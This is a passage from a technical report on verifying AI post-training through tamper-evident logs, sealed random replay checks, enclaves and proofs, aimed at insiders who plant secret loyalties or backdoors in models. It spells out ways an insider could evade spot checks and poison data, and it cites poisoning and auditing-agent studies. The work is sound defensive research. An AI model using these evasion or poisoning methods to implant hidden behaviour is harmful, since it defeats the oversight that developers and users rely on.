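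The closest published precedent for tier 1 is the record that Xia and colleagues write for every update. It includes hashes of the training state before and after the update, the batch of data, the previous record, and a specification that names the base model and the settings. When they removed the hash of the specification, their check accepted a run using a different base model. Without the hash of the batch, it accepted undeclared data, and without the hash of the checkpoint, it accepted a forged final checkpoint.

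### Records that look complete

NVIDIA's documentation on collecting rollouts describes a complete record as the input, the model's reasoning and tool calls, the final output and the score. That is enough for a person to read what happened, but a replay needs the token IDs, because the same text can often correspond to more than one sequence of tokens. *Occamy-1.0* (2026), a report on a model for office work, gives two other reasons why a chat log isn't an exact record. The template that formats a conversation can change earlier messages, and the harness (the program that runs the agent) can leave out some of the model's internal text.

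On long tasks, a harness may also replace part of the conversation with a summary or delete it. Occamy's software records each change, the text before and after it, and the source of any summary. If the text changes without an explanation, the software keeps the rollout for inspection but doesn't train on it. Other developers should adopt this rule, since an insider's edit would also look like an unexplained change.

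A log can become false by accident. In *Miles v0.1*, the harness resends the conversation so far at every turn, and the software compares each message with its stored copy. The loosest setting compares only the sender's role and the visible text. It therefore treats messages that differ only in their tool calls as identical, so training may use a call that the agent never made. Anyone re-running the training should insist on the strictest setting.

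The log must also mark which tokens the model was trained on, because tool responses and inserted summaries are normally excluded. Zhou and colleagues traced one long-standing mismatch at ByteDance to two training programs that had different rules for which tokens to exclude.

A logged version number doesn't prove which weights were used, because an insider could load an altered model onto the sampling servers and give it the current number. The servers should therefore log a hash of the weights they actually loaded. Miles already does something similar when it sends new weights through shared storage. Each server checks every tensor of the updated model against a checksum before loading it.

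Settings can change during a run without an engineer touching them. *FSPO* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that picks one of three groups of settings at eight points during training. The most cautious group has two rollouts per prompt and a temperature of 0.7, and the most exploratory has seven rollouts and a temperature of 1.2. A copy of the starting configuration could therefore give the wrong settings for most of such a run.

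Software can also skip updates. The trainer for OPEN-1B skipped 10 of about 81,000 updates because the gradient was too large, according to Donaghy and colleagues. Re-runners who had the rule could make the same skips, but if an engineer skips an update by hand, they can learn of it only from the log.

If another company hosts the scorer, the log should include the model name from both each request and each reply. *Output Discipline Sets the Floor* (2026) describes a case from 19 September 2026, when a service began sending requests for one DeepSeek model to a newer one without announcing it. The model name in the replies changed, so the researchers could separate the newer model's results from the older one's.

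### How much storage the log needs

Suppose a developer runs 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning on a trillion-parameter model. Each step uses 512 prompts with 16 rollouts per prompt, and the average rollout has 8,000 tokens. The run generates about 8.2 million rollouts and 65.5 billion tokens.

| Part of the log | Calculation | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 65.5 billion tokens × 10 bytes | 655 GB |
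| Expert routing | 65.5 billion tokens × 60 layers × 8 experts × 1 byte | 31 TB |
| Training states, one every 10 steps | 100 states × 1 trillion parameters × 14 bytes | 1.4 PB |

The 10 bytes per token could consist of 4 for the token's ID, 4 for its probability, and 2 for the weight version and a flag showing whether the model wrote the token. This part of the log would fit on one large drive. Even if the developer sampled four times as many rollouts as it used and kept them all, they would take only 2.6 TB.

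Routing takes up 48 times as much space as the rollouts. One byte per choice is enough for up to 256 experts per layer, but the software often uses four, and the example would then need 126 TB. *Miles v0.1* stores each choice as a 32-bit number, which takes about 60 MB for one 32,000-token rollout with the example's layers and experts. *EPIC* (2026) reports the same fourfold difference between two ways of storing routing.

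Developers can sometimes avoid storing the routing data. In Miles's own large demonstration run, routing replay is off, so the trainer computes the expert selection itself and a deterministic re-run reproduces it without a log. When routing is logged, though, the log grows with the length of the rollouts. If rollouts averaged a million tokens, it would take up 3.9 PB, more than the training states.

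The training states make up about 98% of the total. They take 14 bytes per parameter: 12 hold the optimiser's two running averages and a high-precision copy of the weight, and the other 2 hold the lower-precision copy used for most of the computation.

For distillation, the developer should keep the teachers and let the re-runners recompute their outputs, because logging the outputs would take far more storage. In *DeepSeek-V4*, every teacher supplies a probability for each of more than 100,000 possible next tokens. At 2 bytes each, these probabilities would take up 13 PB for the tokens in the example. Ten teachers with a trillion parameters each would take up only 20 TB at 2 bytes per parameter.

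### How often to save the training state

Saving fewer states reduces storage but makes each check longer. To check one update, the re-runners load the last state saved before it and replay every update from there through the one being checked. If the trainer saves a state every *g* steps, the re-runners replay an average of (*g* + 1)/2 updates to check one chosen at random.

The next table continues the hypothetical example and assumes 263 seconds per update, the median step time that *Miles v0.1* reports for a 744-billion-parameter model on 64 GPUs. That time can include waiting for rollouts, which isn't necessary in a replay.

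| Steps between states | Storage | Average updates replayed per check | Average time per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 PB | 1 | 4 minutes |
| 10 | 1.4 PB | 5.5 | 24 minutes |
| 50 | 280 TB | 25.5 | 1.9 hours |
| 100 | 140 TB | 50.5 | 3.7 hours |

If the original run saves its state every 100 steps, checking 20 random updates separately takes about 1,010 replayed updates, slightly more than the whole run contains. If it saves every 10 steps, the same check takes 110. The re-runners can waste less work by checking whole intervals between saved states, but the longer those intervals are, the fewer parts of the run they can check for the same amount of work.

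Saved states also let several clusters share a full replay. One cluster would need about three days to replay all 1,000 updates in order, while ten clusters, each starting from a different saved state, would need about seven hours.

Loading a state also takes time. Xia and colleagues needed about 0.1 seconds to load one and 3.6 seconds to replay an update, but they were training only a small set of added weights. Reading 14 TB at 100 GB per second would take 140 seconds, about half as long as an update in the example. The re-runners may also need the original hardware layout, because some of the optimiser files that Miles writes load only if the model is divided among the GPUs in the same way.

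To test a rollout, the re-runners need the weights that produced it but not the optimiser's averages. When Miles sends weights through shared storage, it writes only the bytes that changed since the last version, which are a small fraction of the total. If the developer kept these files, the re-runners could reconstruct the weights after any update and test the rollouts they produced without a replay. Each file builds on the version before it, so the developer should also save a full copy of the weights from time to time in case a file is lost.

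A sensible compromise for the example is to save a state every 10 steps, keep them all until the re-runners have finished, and then delete all but every tenth one. A later investigation could still reach any update by replaying at most 100.

### What developers already record

An ordinary run already produces much of the tier 1 data, although it often keeps the data only in memory. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes a run in which the sampling software sent the expert choices to the trainer along with the token IDs, much as Miles does. Developers who already do this mainly have to save the same data to permanent storage.

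DeepSeek saves each new token as soon as the model produces it, so an interrupted rollout can resume where it stopped. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, restarting interrupted rollouts from scratch would make the model favour short answers, because short rollouts are more likely to finish before an interruption. Re-runners therefore need to know whether each interrupted rollout was resumed or restarted.

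Debugging tools cover other parts of the log. verl can save each step's rollouts and load them in a later run instead of sampling new ones, which is close to what a replay needs. But it doesn't save validation data, and it may still sample again for prompts that were unfinished when a checkpoint was saved. Tinker, a training service from Thinking Machines, logs the configuration, each step's metrics, checkpoint details and a summary of each rollout.

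A log can easily fail to identify exactly which code ran. Hu, Hu and colleagues save the identifier of the code version and a flag that shows whether anybody had changed the code since, but not what changed. Thinking Machines' *RL Training Outputs* lists a better record, a file of all the differences between the saved version and the code that ran.

Ordinary logs are weakest on information that training can succeed without. Miles, for example, counts the groups of rollouts that it drops because they are too old or never finished, but the count doesn't show what the model wrote in them. Ordinary logs probably also omit the layout of batches. The ZAYA1 software packs rollouts of different lengths together, up to 131,072 tokens per GPU, and packing them differently would change the order in which the gradients are added.

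Most developers record the loss and the size of the gradient, but a hash of the training state after every update is much better at showing where two runs first differ. Hashing added less than 1% to the time per step for Xia and colleagues, whose training state was small. For OPEN-1B it took about 6 seconds per step.

The easiest way to find gaps in the log is to test it during the run. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes software for agents that can replay a log in permissive or strict mode. A program that reads the computer's clock passes in permissive mode but fails in strict mode, which identifies the event that caused the failure. Re-runners who replay a few updates this way on the first day can get the trainers to start logging a missing item before much of it is lost.

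### How long to keep the log, and who may read it

Somebody may notice a hidden loyalty years after training, so the developer should keep the rollouts, scores, labels, configuration and hashes for as long as anyone uses the model, or a later model trained from it or on its output. These records are small, and investigators can read them even if the original GPUs no longer exist. The routing and most of the optimiser data are useful only for an exact replay, so the developer can delete them when it no longer has the hardware for one.

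Keeping the log for so long prolongs the risk that somebody steals the personal details and passwords in it. A competitor who stole the rollouts and scores could also train its own model on them. The company should encrypt the log and give access to few people besides the re-runners, who should work on machines that can't send data out of the company.

A user may also ask the developer to delete a conversation that was used in training. If the developer encrypts each conversation with its own key, it can delete that key and leave the rest of the log intact. The re-runners then can't replay the update that used the conversation, but they can start again from the next saved state. In the example, they would lose at most 10 updates out of 1,000. An insider could abuse this by asking the developer to delete a poisoned conversation, so someone outside the training team should approve and record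 each request.

The hash of a deleted conversation can still reveal the text if it was short, because anyone who guesses the text can hash the guess and compare. Xia and colleagues' design prevents this by adding a secret random number to each record before hashing it.

Unlike passwords, the names of users and computers should stay in the internal log, because investigators who find an altered setting will want to know who changed it. Hu, Hu and colleagues leave these names out of the evidence they share, which is sensible for publication.

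### Why the original trainers should not be the only writers

If the original trainers write the whole log, an insider among them can record false data from the start. Sealing the log makes later edits detectable but doesn't prevent this. In one test, Xia and colleagues deliberately recorded the size of one update as zero and then sealed the log. The seal was valid, and the checker found the false value only by recomputing the update and getting about 0.085. Re-runners can't recompute an engineer's reason for restarting a job or what a website returned last month, so they need a second source for records like these.

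Like the gateway for sandbox responses, the best second source is a system that already handles the data and belongs to another team. In *Occamy-1.0*, every request from an agent to the model passes through a proxy, an intermediate program that records the exact tokens, their probabilities and the model version. The software also closes the record before it grades the rollout, so nobody can adjust the record to suit the grade. The paper presents this as a way to get accurate training data, but if a security team ran the proxy, it would also limit what an insider could falsify. Similarly, the cluster scheduler can record restarts, and the deployment system can compute the hash of the weights that users get.

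Two records of the same event sometimes differ for innocent reasons. If a network request fails and the software sends it again, one system may count two requests and the other only one. Occamy gives every turn a fixed identifier, so a repeated request doesn't count as a new action. Both records should use the same identifiers.

A small company may not have separate teams for the scheduler, the proxy and the storage. It can still have each system send its records directly to storage where the training team can add entries but not change or delete them. An insider could then add a false record but couldn't remove the true one, and the re-runners would find two entries for the same rollout.

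## Sealing the log and choosing which steps to re-run

A developer that replays only some updates must choose them in a way that the original trainers can't predict or influence. Several research groups have designed procedures for this, mostly for customers who pay another company to fine-tune a model. In each procedure, the trainer finalizes the record before a random draw selects which parts to replay.

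### The protocol

Xia and colleagues describe a detailed version in *ReplayAudit*, published in November 2026. With re-runners in place of the customer's auditor, it works like this:

1. Before training, both teams agree on a specification. It identifies the base checkpoint, code, data and settings, and also fixes how many steps the re-runners will draw and by what rule.
2. During training, the software logs every update with the hashes listed in the previous section. One of them covers the previous record, so changing an early record would change all the later ones. Every few steps, the software saves the full training state.
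3. When training ends, the original trainers seal the log by handing over a hash that covers all the records and the final weights. The re-runners confirm that they have it and note the time.
4. The re-runners draw steps at random.
5. For each drawn step, they load the last state saved before it and check the file's hash against the log.
6. They replay every update from that state through the drawn step and compare hashes after each one.

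A missing file counts as a failure, just as a mismatch does. If the re-runners' own software crashes, the result is inconclusive and they try again.

The re-runners should also check that the records form one continuous run. The state after each update should match the state before the next, the first state should contain the base checkpoint's weights, and the last should contain the delivered weights. Without this check, a trainer could submit records from one run and a model from another, as Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) point out in *SciCheck*. The check needs only the logged hashes, so it can cover every step.

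### Why the draw comes after the seal

If an insider knew the draw in advance, they could tamper only with steps outside it, and every check would pass. Even if they learned the draw after tampering, they could move the tampering to a step outside it as long as the log wasn't yet sealed. Suppose they had edited the weights at step 600 and learned that the re-runners would check that step. They could go back to the unedited weights, repeat the training honestly up to step 700, and make the edit there instead.

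Knowing even part of which steps will be checked also helps an insider. In one version of their protocol, Nguyen and colleagues draw a fixed number of segments and reveal some after each epoch (one pass through the training data). Once all of them have been revealed, the trainer knows that nobody will check the rest of the run. The proposed remedy is to decide whether to check each segment independently, with the same probability, so that nobody can predict later draws from earlier ones. Jin and colleagues warn that checks during training can also reveal how often and where the checker looks, so they recommend waiting until training has finished whenever possible.

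A developer can follow this advice and still run the daily replays suggested earlier for catching software upgrades that break exact replay, if two conditions hold. The original trainers must seal each day's log before that day's draw, and the re-runners must draw steps from each part of the log independently.

The random numbers used to choose the steps must not come from the original trainers, and the draw should not depend on the seal alone. If the seal alone determined the draw, an insider could change an irrelevant detail in the log, calculate the resulting draw, and repeat until the draw missed the tampering. This would take about nine attempts against a check that normally catches the tampering 89% of the time. In the design by Xia and colleagues, the draw combines the seal with the next number from a public randomness beacon, a service that regularly publishes numbers nobody can predict.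 Anyone can then confirm that the re-runners drew the right steps. The trainers must not be allowed to submit a second seal after seeing the number.

### How many steps to check

Call a step invalid if replaying it from its logged inputs doesn't give the logged result. If *k* of *N* steps are invalid and the re-runners check *s* of them, the probability that they find at least one invalid step is

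1 − C(N − k, s) / C(N, s)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The fraction is the share of all possible draws that contain only valid steps. For a run of 1,000 steps, the formula gives:

| Steps checked | 1 invalid step | 10 invalid steps | 100 invalid steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5% | 40% | Over 99% |
| 200 | 20% | 89% | Nearly 100% |
| 500 | 50% | 99.9% | Nearly 100% |
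| 900 | 90% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

An insider may need only one invalid step. If they edit the weights at step 600, the edit changes all the later weights, but the later steps are still valid, as Xia and colleagues explain, because each one correctly computes an update from the weights it was given. An insider could therefore fine-tune a copy of the model elsewhere until it had a secret loyalty, then swap its weights into the run between two updates. Re-runners who checked 200 of the 1,000 steps would miss the swap four times out of five.

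The chance of finding an edit also depends on its position. Suppose the software saves a state every 10 steps and the re-runners draw 50 steps. To reach a drawn step, they have to replay the earlier steps in its interval. They would therefore have a 40% chance of finding an edit in an interval's first step, since drawing any of the ten steps would reveal it. They would have only a 5% chance of finding an edit in the last step, because they would have to draw that exact step. An insider who knows when the software saves its states would put the edit in the last step.

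The re-runners can remove this advantage by drawing whole intervals and replaying each one to the end. The probability of finding a single invalid step then equals the share of the run they replay. Several invalid steps may be no easier to find, because the insider can put them all in one interval. If the re-runners draw 20 of 100 intervals, they have a 20% chance of finding any of ten invalid steps when all ten are in the same interval, compared with about 90% when they are in ten different intervals.

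Spot checks therefore work well against a provider that skips half the training to save money, but poorly against an insider who needs to tamper with only one step. To be 90% sure of finding that step, the re-runners have to replay 90% of the run, so they might as well replay all of it if the stage is short, as supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning usually are. A full replay may also be practical for reinforcement learning, since it would take only 4 of the 20 units in the earlier example.

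A developer that can't afford this should at least measure how far the weights moved between each pair of saved states, which requires no replay. Copying in weights from another run might cause an unusually large jump, so the re-runners should replay every interval with such a jump. They can then choose at random which of the remaining intervals to replay.

### What ReplayAudit achieved

Xia and colleagues tested their protocol on LoRA fine-tuning. In the main demonstration, they trained Qwen2.5-7B for 100 steps and saved a state every five steps. They planted three faults: a false loss at step 19, a false update size of zero at step 35 (the example mentioned earlier), and a skipped update at step 51. After the log was sealed, the software drew ten steps to check. The first seven passed and step 35 failed, which ended the audit after 34 replayed steps and about 145 seconds, compared with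 363 seconds for the training itself. Separate checks of steps 19 and 51 found the other two faults, and a check of an honest step passed.

This is good evidence that the software works, but one random sample can't show how often it would find tampering. If every step had been equally likely to be drawn, ten draws would have included at least one of the three faults only 27% of the time.

*ReplayAudit* is more likely to draw steps that look unusual. It ranks steps by the change in loss and the size of the update, then takes about 80% of its draws from the top 15%. To test whether this saves time, Xia and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 100 steps with different kinds of tampering. They calculated how many draws would give at least a 90% chance of including a tampered step, then timed audits with that many draws.

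| Tampering | Equal chances | Favouring unusual steps | Change in audit time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate quadrupled at 5 steps | 37 draws, 265 seconds | 12 draws, 135 seconds | −49% |
| Learning rate quadrupled at 10 steps | 20 draws, 189 seconds | 6 draws, 63 seconds | −67% |
| Update skipped at 5 steps | 37 draws, 265 seconds | 46 draws, 365 seconds | +38% |

The ranking helped find steps with an altered learning rate because many of them looked unusual, but most skipped updates didn't. In longer runs of the 7-billion-parameter model, the top 15% of the ranking included 9 of 15 steps with a quadrupled learning rate but only 1 of 15 skipped updates.

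These savings would be hard to achieve in practice. Xia and colleagues calculated the number of draws using knowledge that real re-runners wouldn't have, namely which steps had been altered. They also timed every audit on the same honest run. Since the trainer reports the figures used in the ranking, a dishonest trainer can make the altered steps look ordinary. When this was simulated on a 200-step run, the method needed 92 draws, compared with 74 when all steps were equally likely to be drawn. Re-runners would do better to favour steps that other teams' systems have flagged, such as those where the cluster scheduler's log shows a restart.

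The timings also support replaying a short stage in full. When Xia and colleagues checked all 100 steps, the audit took 766 seconds because the software handled each step separately and replayed 395 updates. At that speed, replaying the 100 updates once, in order, would take about 194 seconds, less than the 265 seconds for 37 equally likely draws, and would find every invalid step.

Their strongest result is still the exact replay of 2,100 updates mentioned earlier: 900 on Qwen2.5-7B, 900 on Llama-3.1-8B and 300 on Qwen2.5-14B. The replays used the same GPU type and software as the original runs, with deterministic settings. These settings slowed the 7-billion-parameter model's training by 13% to 50%, depending on text length. The protocol does not cover harmful examples in the agreed training data or collusion between the trainer and the auditor.

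### When the check allows small differences

Other systems accept results that are close but not identical, so that the verifier can use different hardware or the trainer can avoid deterministic software. The idea goes back to proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021. The trainer logs intermediate weights and the data used between them. The verifier repeats part of the training, giving priority to the largest updates, and accepts the log if the resulting weights are close enough to the recorded ones. According to Nguyen and colleagues, later work showed that a cheat could construct a passing log with less computation than honest training would take.

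An allowance for rounding differences also gives an attacker room to make small changes. *OVIG* measures how much room in an experiment where the attacker altered each update as much as the check permitted. The aim was to push the model towards chosen wrong answers on 100 examples where it had only narrowly preferred the right one. With a check on the distance between weights, as in proof-of-learning, the attack on a 4-billion-parameter model changed none of the answers when the verifier compared weights after every step, 31% when it compared them every 400 steps, and all of them when it compared them every 2,000. Longer replays build up more rounding error, so the check has to allow larger differences.

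| System | Whom or what the customer has to trust | Accepted difference | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReplayAudit (Xia and colleagues) | An auditor who can see the weights and data | None | 14 billion parameters |
| *OVIG* | Most members of a committee, and honest measurement of normal differences | Gradient differences up to three times those measured in honest runs | 4 billion parameters |
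| SciCheck (Nguyen and colleagues) | One verifier | A difference in weights, based on the verifier's own training run | 500,000 parameters |
| AFTUNE (Jin and colleagues) | A secure enclave | Small rounding errors | 14 billion parameters |

*OVIG* compares gradients instead of weights. Before training, somebody runs the same procedure on several types of GPU and measures how much the gradients normally differ. The committee later replays random intervals and rejects any whose gradients differ by more than that. The same attack changed none of the answers under this check, even with 2,000 steps between comparisons. This result is encouraging, but the researchers designed both the attack and their version of the older check, and they excluded attacks on the optimiser's running averages.

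The committee in *OVIG*'s main example replays only 5% of the intervals, so it has a 5% chance of finding tampering confined to one interval. The replay adds about 14% to the computation. The scheme relies on a deposit, about $490 in the example, that the provider loses if any replayed interval fails. Losing the deposit may deter a company that cheats to save computing time, but it would hardly deter an insider who wants control of a frontier model.

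In SciCheck, the verifier trains a separate model to learn what honest training looks like, then repeats ten random segments of the submitted run. This takes 1.5 to 2.3 times as long as training the model again. Nguyen and colleagues also faked parts of some runs by copying statistics from genuine training. They could distinguish these runs from honest ones only by repeating the computation, not with any of their statistical tests.

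One faked run passed even though the draw included a segment whose last 15 of 50 steps were fake. The segment's recorded weights were off by 58% of the distance they should have moved, which was within the 65% limit for that model. The limit was that loose because the verifier's own GPU didn't repeat its calculations exactly. A trainer who tampered with only one segment would be caught between 1.5% and 12% of the time, depending on the length of the run.

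A developer whose re-runners have the same GPUs and software as the original trainers should require exact matches. The developer then doesn't have to decide how much difference to accept, and an attacker can't hide tampering within an accepted difference.

### Secure enclaves and cryptographic proofs

A secure enclave is a protected part of a processor that isolates a program even from the computer's owner and can prove to outsiders which program it is running. Jin and colleagues found that training a small image model inside a CPU enclave took 31 times as long as normal, and large language models didn't fit into its memory. These limits make it hard to run all of post-training in CPU enclaves, though doing so might remove the need for a re-run. GPUs with enclaves are beginning to appear, but support varies between types of chip.

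AFTUNE therefore trains on ordinary GPUs and uses a CPU enclave only to recompute randomly chosen blocks afterwards. The customer gets a verdict without seeing the weights. For Qwen3-14B, recording added 11% to 28% to training time and took up 179 to 304 GB for every 2,048 training examples. Checking one block took 30 seconds to two minutes.

The chance of detection depends heavily on the attack. Jin and colleagues calculate that checking 5% of the blocks would have a 99% chance of exposing a provider that skipped half the steps. But a provider that altered a tenth of the parameters at one step could escape detection half the time, even if the enclave checked half the blocks. AFTUNE removes the need to trust the person who re-runs the training, but it still has to repeat the computation. An enclave would also train on an insider's poisoned examples like any others.

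Zero-knowledge proofs, which VRMaaS uses for reward-model scores, could also cover training, but this is much harder because the proof has to include the gradients and the optimiser. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) reports that existing systems stop at about 13 billion parameters. At that size, proving one LoRA update takes about 250 seconds on an A100 GPU. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reports 17 to 31 seconds per LoRA update and less than 0.2 seconds to check the final proof.

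Proving 1,000 updates at 250 seconds each would take one GPU almost three days, which is tolerable, but those updates use small batches and change only a small set of added weights. For full training, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate that proofs multiply the computation by about 500,000. Proving post-training that took 20 units of computation would then take 10 million units, while re-running it takes 20.

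Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that a different design could reduce this enormously. The trainer would publish hashes of intermediate results during normal training and later prove only randomly chosen parts. They estimate that this would slow training by 2% to 10%, and that a deployable proof of concept is about 36 months away. Thirteen problems remain open, and the design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning or mixtures of experts. Like other random checks, it would also usually miss rare errors. If 1% of a matrix's entries were wrong, checking 4,605 random entries would almost certainly reveal it, but if only one entry per million were wrong, the same check would reveal it less than 0.5% of the time.

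People re-running the training inside the company can already see the weights and data, so an ordinary replay gives them evidence as direct as enclaves or proofs would, using far fewer resources. Enclaves and proofs are more useful when an outside body has to check the training without seeing the model.

### Reinforcement learning inside a developer

ReplayAudit, OVIG, SciCheck and AFTUNE were built mainly for supervised training that a customer outsources, and none of their experiments includes reinforcement learning. A developer that wants to check its own reinforcement learning would have to change the protocol in several ways.

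The largest change is in what counts as an invalid step. In fine-tuning, the customer usually supplies the data, so the main worry is that the provider didn't train on it as agreed. In reinforcement learning, an insider can instead falsify the rollouts or scores, and a step computed correctly from those false inputs still counts as valid under the formula. If an insider falsified scores at ten steps and changed nothing else, *k* would be 0.

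The re-runners therefore have to check both the inputs and the updates in each drawn interval. In the earlier example, with 8,192 rollouts per step, 20 intervals of 10 steps would contain about 1.6 million rollouts. The re-runners could rescore all of them, then regenerate a random sample and repeat its tool calls. They should still test the rollouts outside the drawn intervals against their seeds.

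The specification also has to change because, although a customer can hash the fine-tuning data before training begins, the rollouts don't exist yet. The developer can agree in advance only on the prompts, the version of the scorer, and the rules for setting seeds and selecting rollouts. Frontier developers also change settings and data during a run, so the original trainers should seal each change before it takes effect, and the re-runners should always replay the interval that contains it.

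Storage is also a bigger problem at frontier scale. A saved state took up about 61 MB in Xia and colleagues' LoRA tests on a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 14 TB in the trillion-parameter example. Nguyen and colleagues cut storage by a factor of 5 to 17 by drawing segments after each epoch and deleting the states that the draw didn't select. A developer could do the same every day, but should keep some of the unselected states because a later investigation may need to start from a segment that wasn't drawn.

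Finally, the original trainers and the re-runners may report to the same executive, unlike a customer and a provider, which are separate organisations. The published protocols don't protect against a trainer and a checker who work together, except that OVIG can tolerate a dishonest minority on its committee. If the developer gives the seal to an outside body and uses a public beacon for the draw, the executive can't rewrite the log unnoticed or choose which steps the re-runners check.

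## Judging a match or a mismatch

When the re-runners have finished their checks, the developer has to decide what the results mean and whether to release the model.

### What a match proves

If the re-runners replay all of post-training and get exactly the weights the developer is about to deploy, they have shown that the logged inputs and archived code turn this base checkpoint into those weights. This means nobody trained the model on anything outside the log or edited the weights along the way. Donaghy and colleagues make the same claim for OPEN-1B, calling its final hash definitive proof that training went exactly as declared.

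Even when the replay matches, the declared training can itself be harmful. Two insiders might have the same set of conversations for making the model loyal to a politician. One fine-tunes a private copy of the model on them and swaps its weights into the run at step 600, so the replay fails to match at that step. The other adds the conversations to the fine-tuning data under the name "political discussion, batch 14". The replay trains on batch 14 too, so every hash matches.

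A match from a spot check proves less than a match from replaying the whole run. Xia and colleagues point out that a passed audit shows only that the checked intervals agree with the sealed records. A developer that announces a match should therefore say how much of the run the re-runners replayed.

### Where an insider could interfere

The table shows which checks could expose each of ten kinds of interference. "Yes" means the check should expose the interference if it covers the affected part of the run. "Maybe" means the outcome depends on somebody noticing something odd.

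| Interference | Replay | Regeneration | Relabelling | Fresh re-run | Input review | Hash of deployed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights edited outside training | Yes | No | No | Maybe | No | No |
| Undeclared data | Yes | No | No | Maybe | No | No |
| Declared but harmful data | No | No | No | No | Maybe | No |
| Swapped reward model | No | Yes | No | Maybe | No | No |
| Flipped labels | No | No | Yes | Maybe | Maybe | No |
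| Skewed choice of prompts | No | No | No | No | Maybe | No |
| Skewed choice of rollouts | No | Yes | No | Maybe | Maybe | No |
| Malicious rubric | No | No | No | No | Maybe | No |
| Altered training code that both teams use | No | No | No | No | Maybe | No |
| Weights swapped before deployment | No | No | No | Maybe | No | Yes |

Relabelling exposes flipped labels only if the re-runners sample by topic, and regenerating rollouts exposes a skewed selection only if the log includes the unused ones. The fresh re-run in the table collects new rollouts, scores and labels but keeps the original data, prompts, rubrics and code, so any faults in those remain.

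The last row needs a check that continues after release, because an insider could also swap the weights a month later. Banerjee and Aarne recommend periodically checking the model that users get against a reference hash, ideally through a hardware-enforced channel. They also warn that someone could swap the system prompt, the hidden instructions a developer puts before every conversation. A new prompt could contain the password for a backdoor while the weights stay the same, so the developer should hash the prompt too.

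Only input review might catch harmful data, skewed prompts, a malicious rubric or altered shared code, and its rating for each is "Maybe". All four are part of the recipe that both teams follow.

### Whether the check is worth having

An insider who knows about the replay will choose one of those four. A sceptic could conclude that the developer has used a lot of compute to stop only careless insiders, and may also have made things worse, because colleagues who hear that a model has passed may read its training data less carefully.

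Without a replay, reading the training data achieves little, because an insider can train the model on data that isn't in the record. A replay forces the insider to put the harmful material into a record that other people can read. The record also shows who added each file, and it lasts as long as the developer keeps the log. A reviewer who misses the material this year may find it next year with a better tool.

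This reply is convincing if the insider needs material that looks harmful, such as conversations in which the assistant encourages violence, but much weaker if harmless-looking material would work. Its strength also depends on how many people inspect the data. Gensyn published the data for OPEN-1B, so anyone can search it, but far fewer people will read a frontier developer's log.

### How well reviewers find harmful inputs

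Reviewers have an easier task than filters because they only have to find one suspicious item and ask where it came from. A filter has to remove nearly all the poison to protect the model. Banerjee and Aarne calculate that even if a filter caught 99.9% of poisoned pretraining text, an attacker could still plant a simple backdoor by poisoning 0.00029% of a very large corpus.

Crude poison is fairly easy to detect, even for the small commercial model that Lamerton and Roger used as a monitor, but subtle poison can be very hard to detect. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested data that gave models a hidden preference for a particular person, country or religion. An AI judge that had been told exactly how the attack worked flagged at most 5.8% of the poisoned examples, although similar judges caught every poisoned example from several older attacks. The examples also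 looked harmless to the researchers, though they did not formally test human reviewers.

The attack's strength also depended on the poisoned share of the dataset, whereas the pretraining backdoors described earlier needed only a fixed number of documents. This helps the re-runners, because an insider would have to supply a large part of a dataset, and it is easier to check who supplied a dataset than to see what is wrong with it.

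Reviewers do better if they can test the model as well as read its training data. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, gave an AI agent eight maliciously fine-tuned models and five harmless ones, and ran 20 audits of each. When the agent could only read the training data, it detected 23.1% of the malicious cases at a false-alarm rate of 1%. When it could also summarise the whole dataset, run code, and question the model from before and after fine-tuning, it detected 56.2%. It could read a few examples, guess what they were meant to teach, and test the guess on both models. Re-runners can do the same, because they have a checkpoint from before and after every stage.

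The 56.2% figure is fragile because it allows a 1% false alarm rate, which is a single false alarm in the 100 audits of harmless models. With no false alarms allowed, the same tools detected only 6.2%. Combining several audits seems more reliable. With no false alarms, an agent that could read the data and question the models detected 5.6% of malicious cases alone and 49.4% after reading the reports of ten earlier audits. Most of the attacks were meant to remove safeguards, so these figures may not apply to attacks that instill a political loyalty. The agent was Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, and current models may do better.

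Reading a sample of the data isn't always enough. In one of the malicious datasets, only 1% of the examples were harmful, and the agent succeeded after other models had summarised every part of the data. Re-runners should therefore have a model read everything, even if people can read only a little.

How well a model reviews rollouts depends heavily on whether it reasons before it answers. *Hail to the Thief* (2025) studied reinforcement learning in which participants share rollouts and some send poisoned ones. A 14-billion-parameter judge missed almost 86% of one kind of poisoned rollout when it gave its verdict immediately, but only 3.75% when it reasoned step by step first. Reasoning makes the review slower, since the judge has to write it out for every rollout.

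False alarms are a bigger problem for rollouts than for datasets. If a developer reviewed 100 datasets and 1% of the harmless ones raised an alarm, people would have about one false alarm to investigate. The trillion-parameter example in an earlier section had 8.2 million rollouts, so the same rate would give about 82,000. The re-runners could sort the flagged rollouts by topic and by whom they favour, then read some from each group. False alarms should be more scattered than an insider's rollouts, which should cluster around whatever the insider wants.

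Reviewers of code and rubrics need a list of things to look for. The closest evidence comes from finance, where *Can LLMs Catch a Rigged Backtest?* (2026) planted 48 flaws in backtests, which estimate how a trading strategy would have performed in the past. An AI auditor found 35 of the flaws in code without help, and all 48 with a list of the eight types. Without the list, it found only one of six cases of a subtle type, in which the code prepares the data using information from the whole period. The interference table could be the start of such a list for post-training. But a list helps only with tricks that somebody has already thought of, so some reviewers should work without it.

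The same reviewers should also see the data from every stage. In their research agenda on secret loyalties, Kwon and colleagues warn that an attacker could split the poisoned data between pretraining and post-training so that each part looks harmless. A group that reviewed only the fine-tuning data would have no reason to object to the part it saw.

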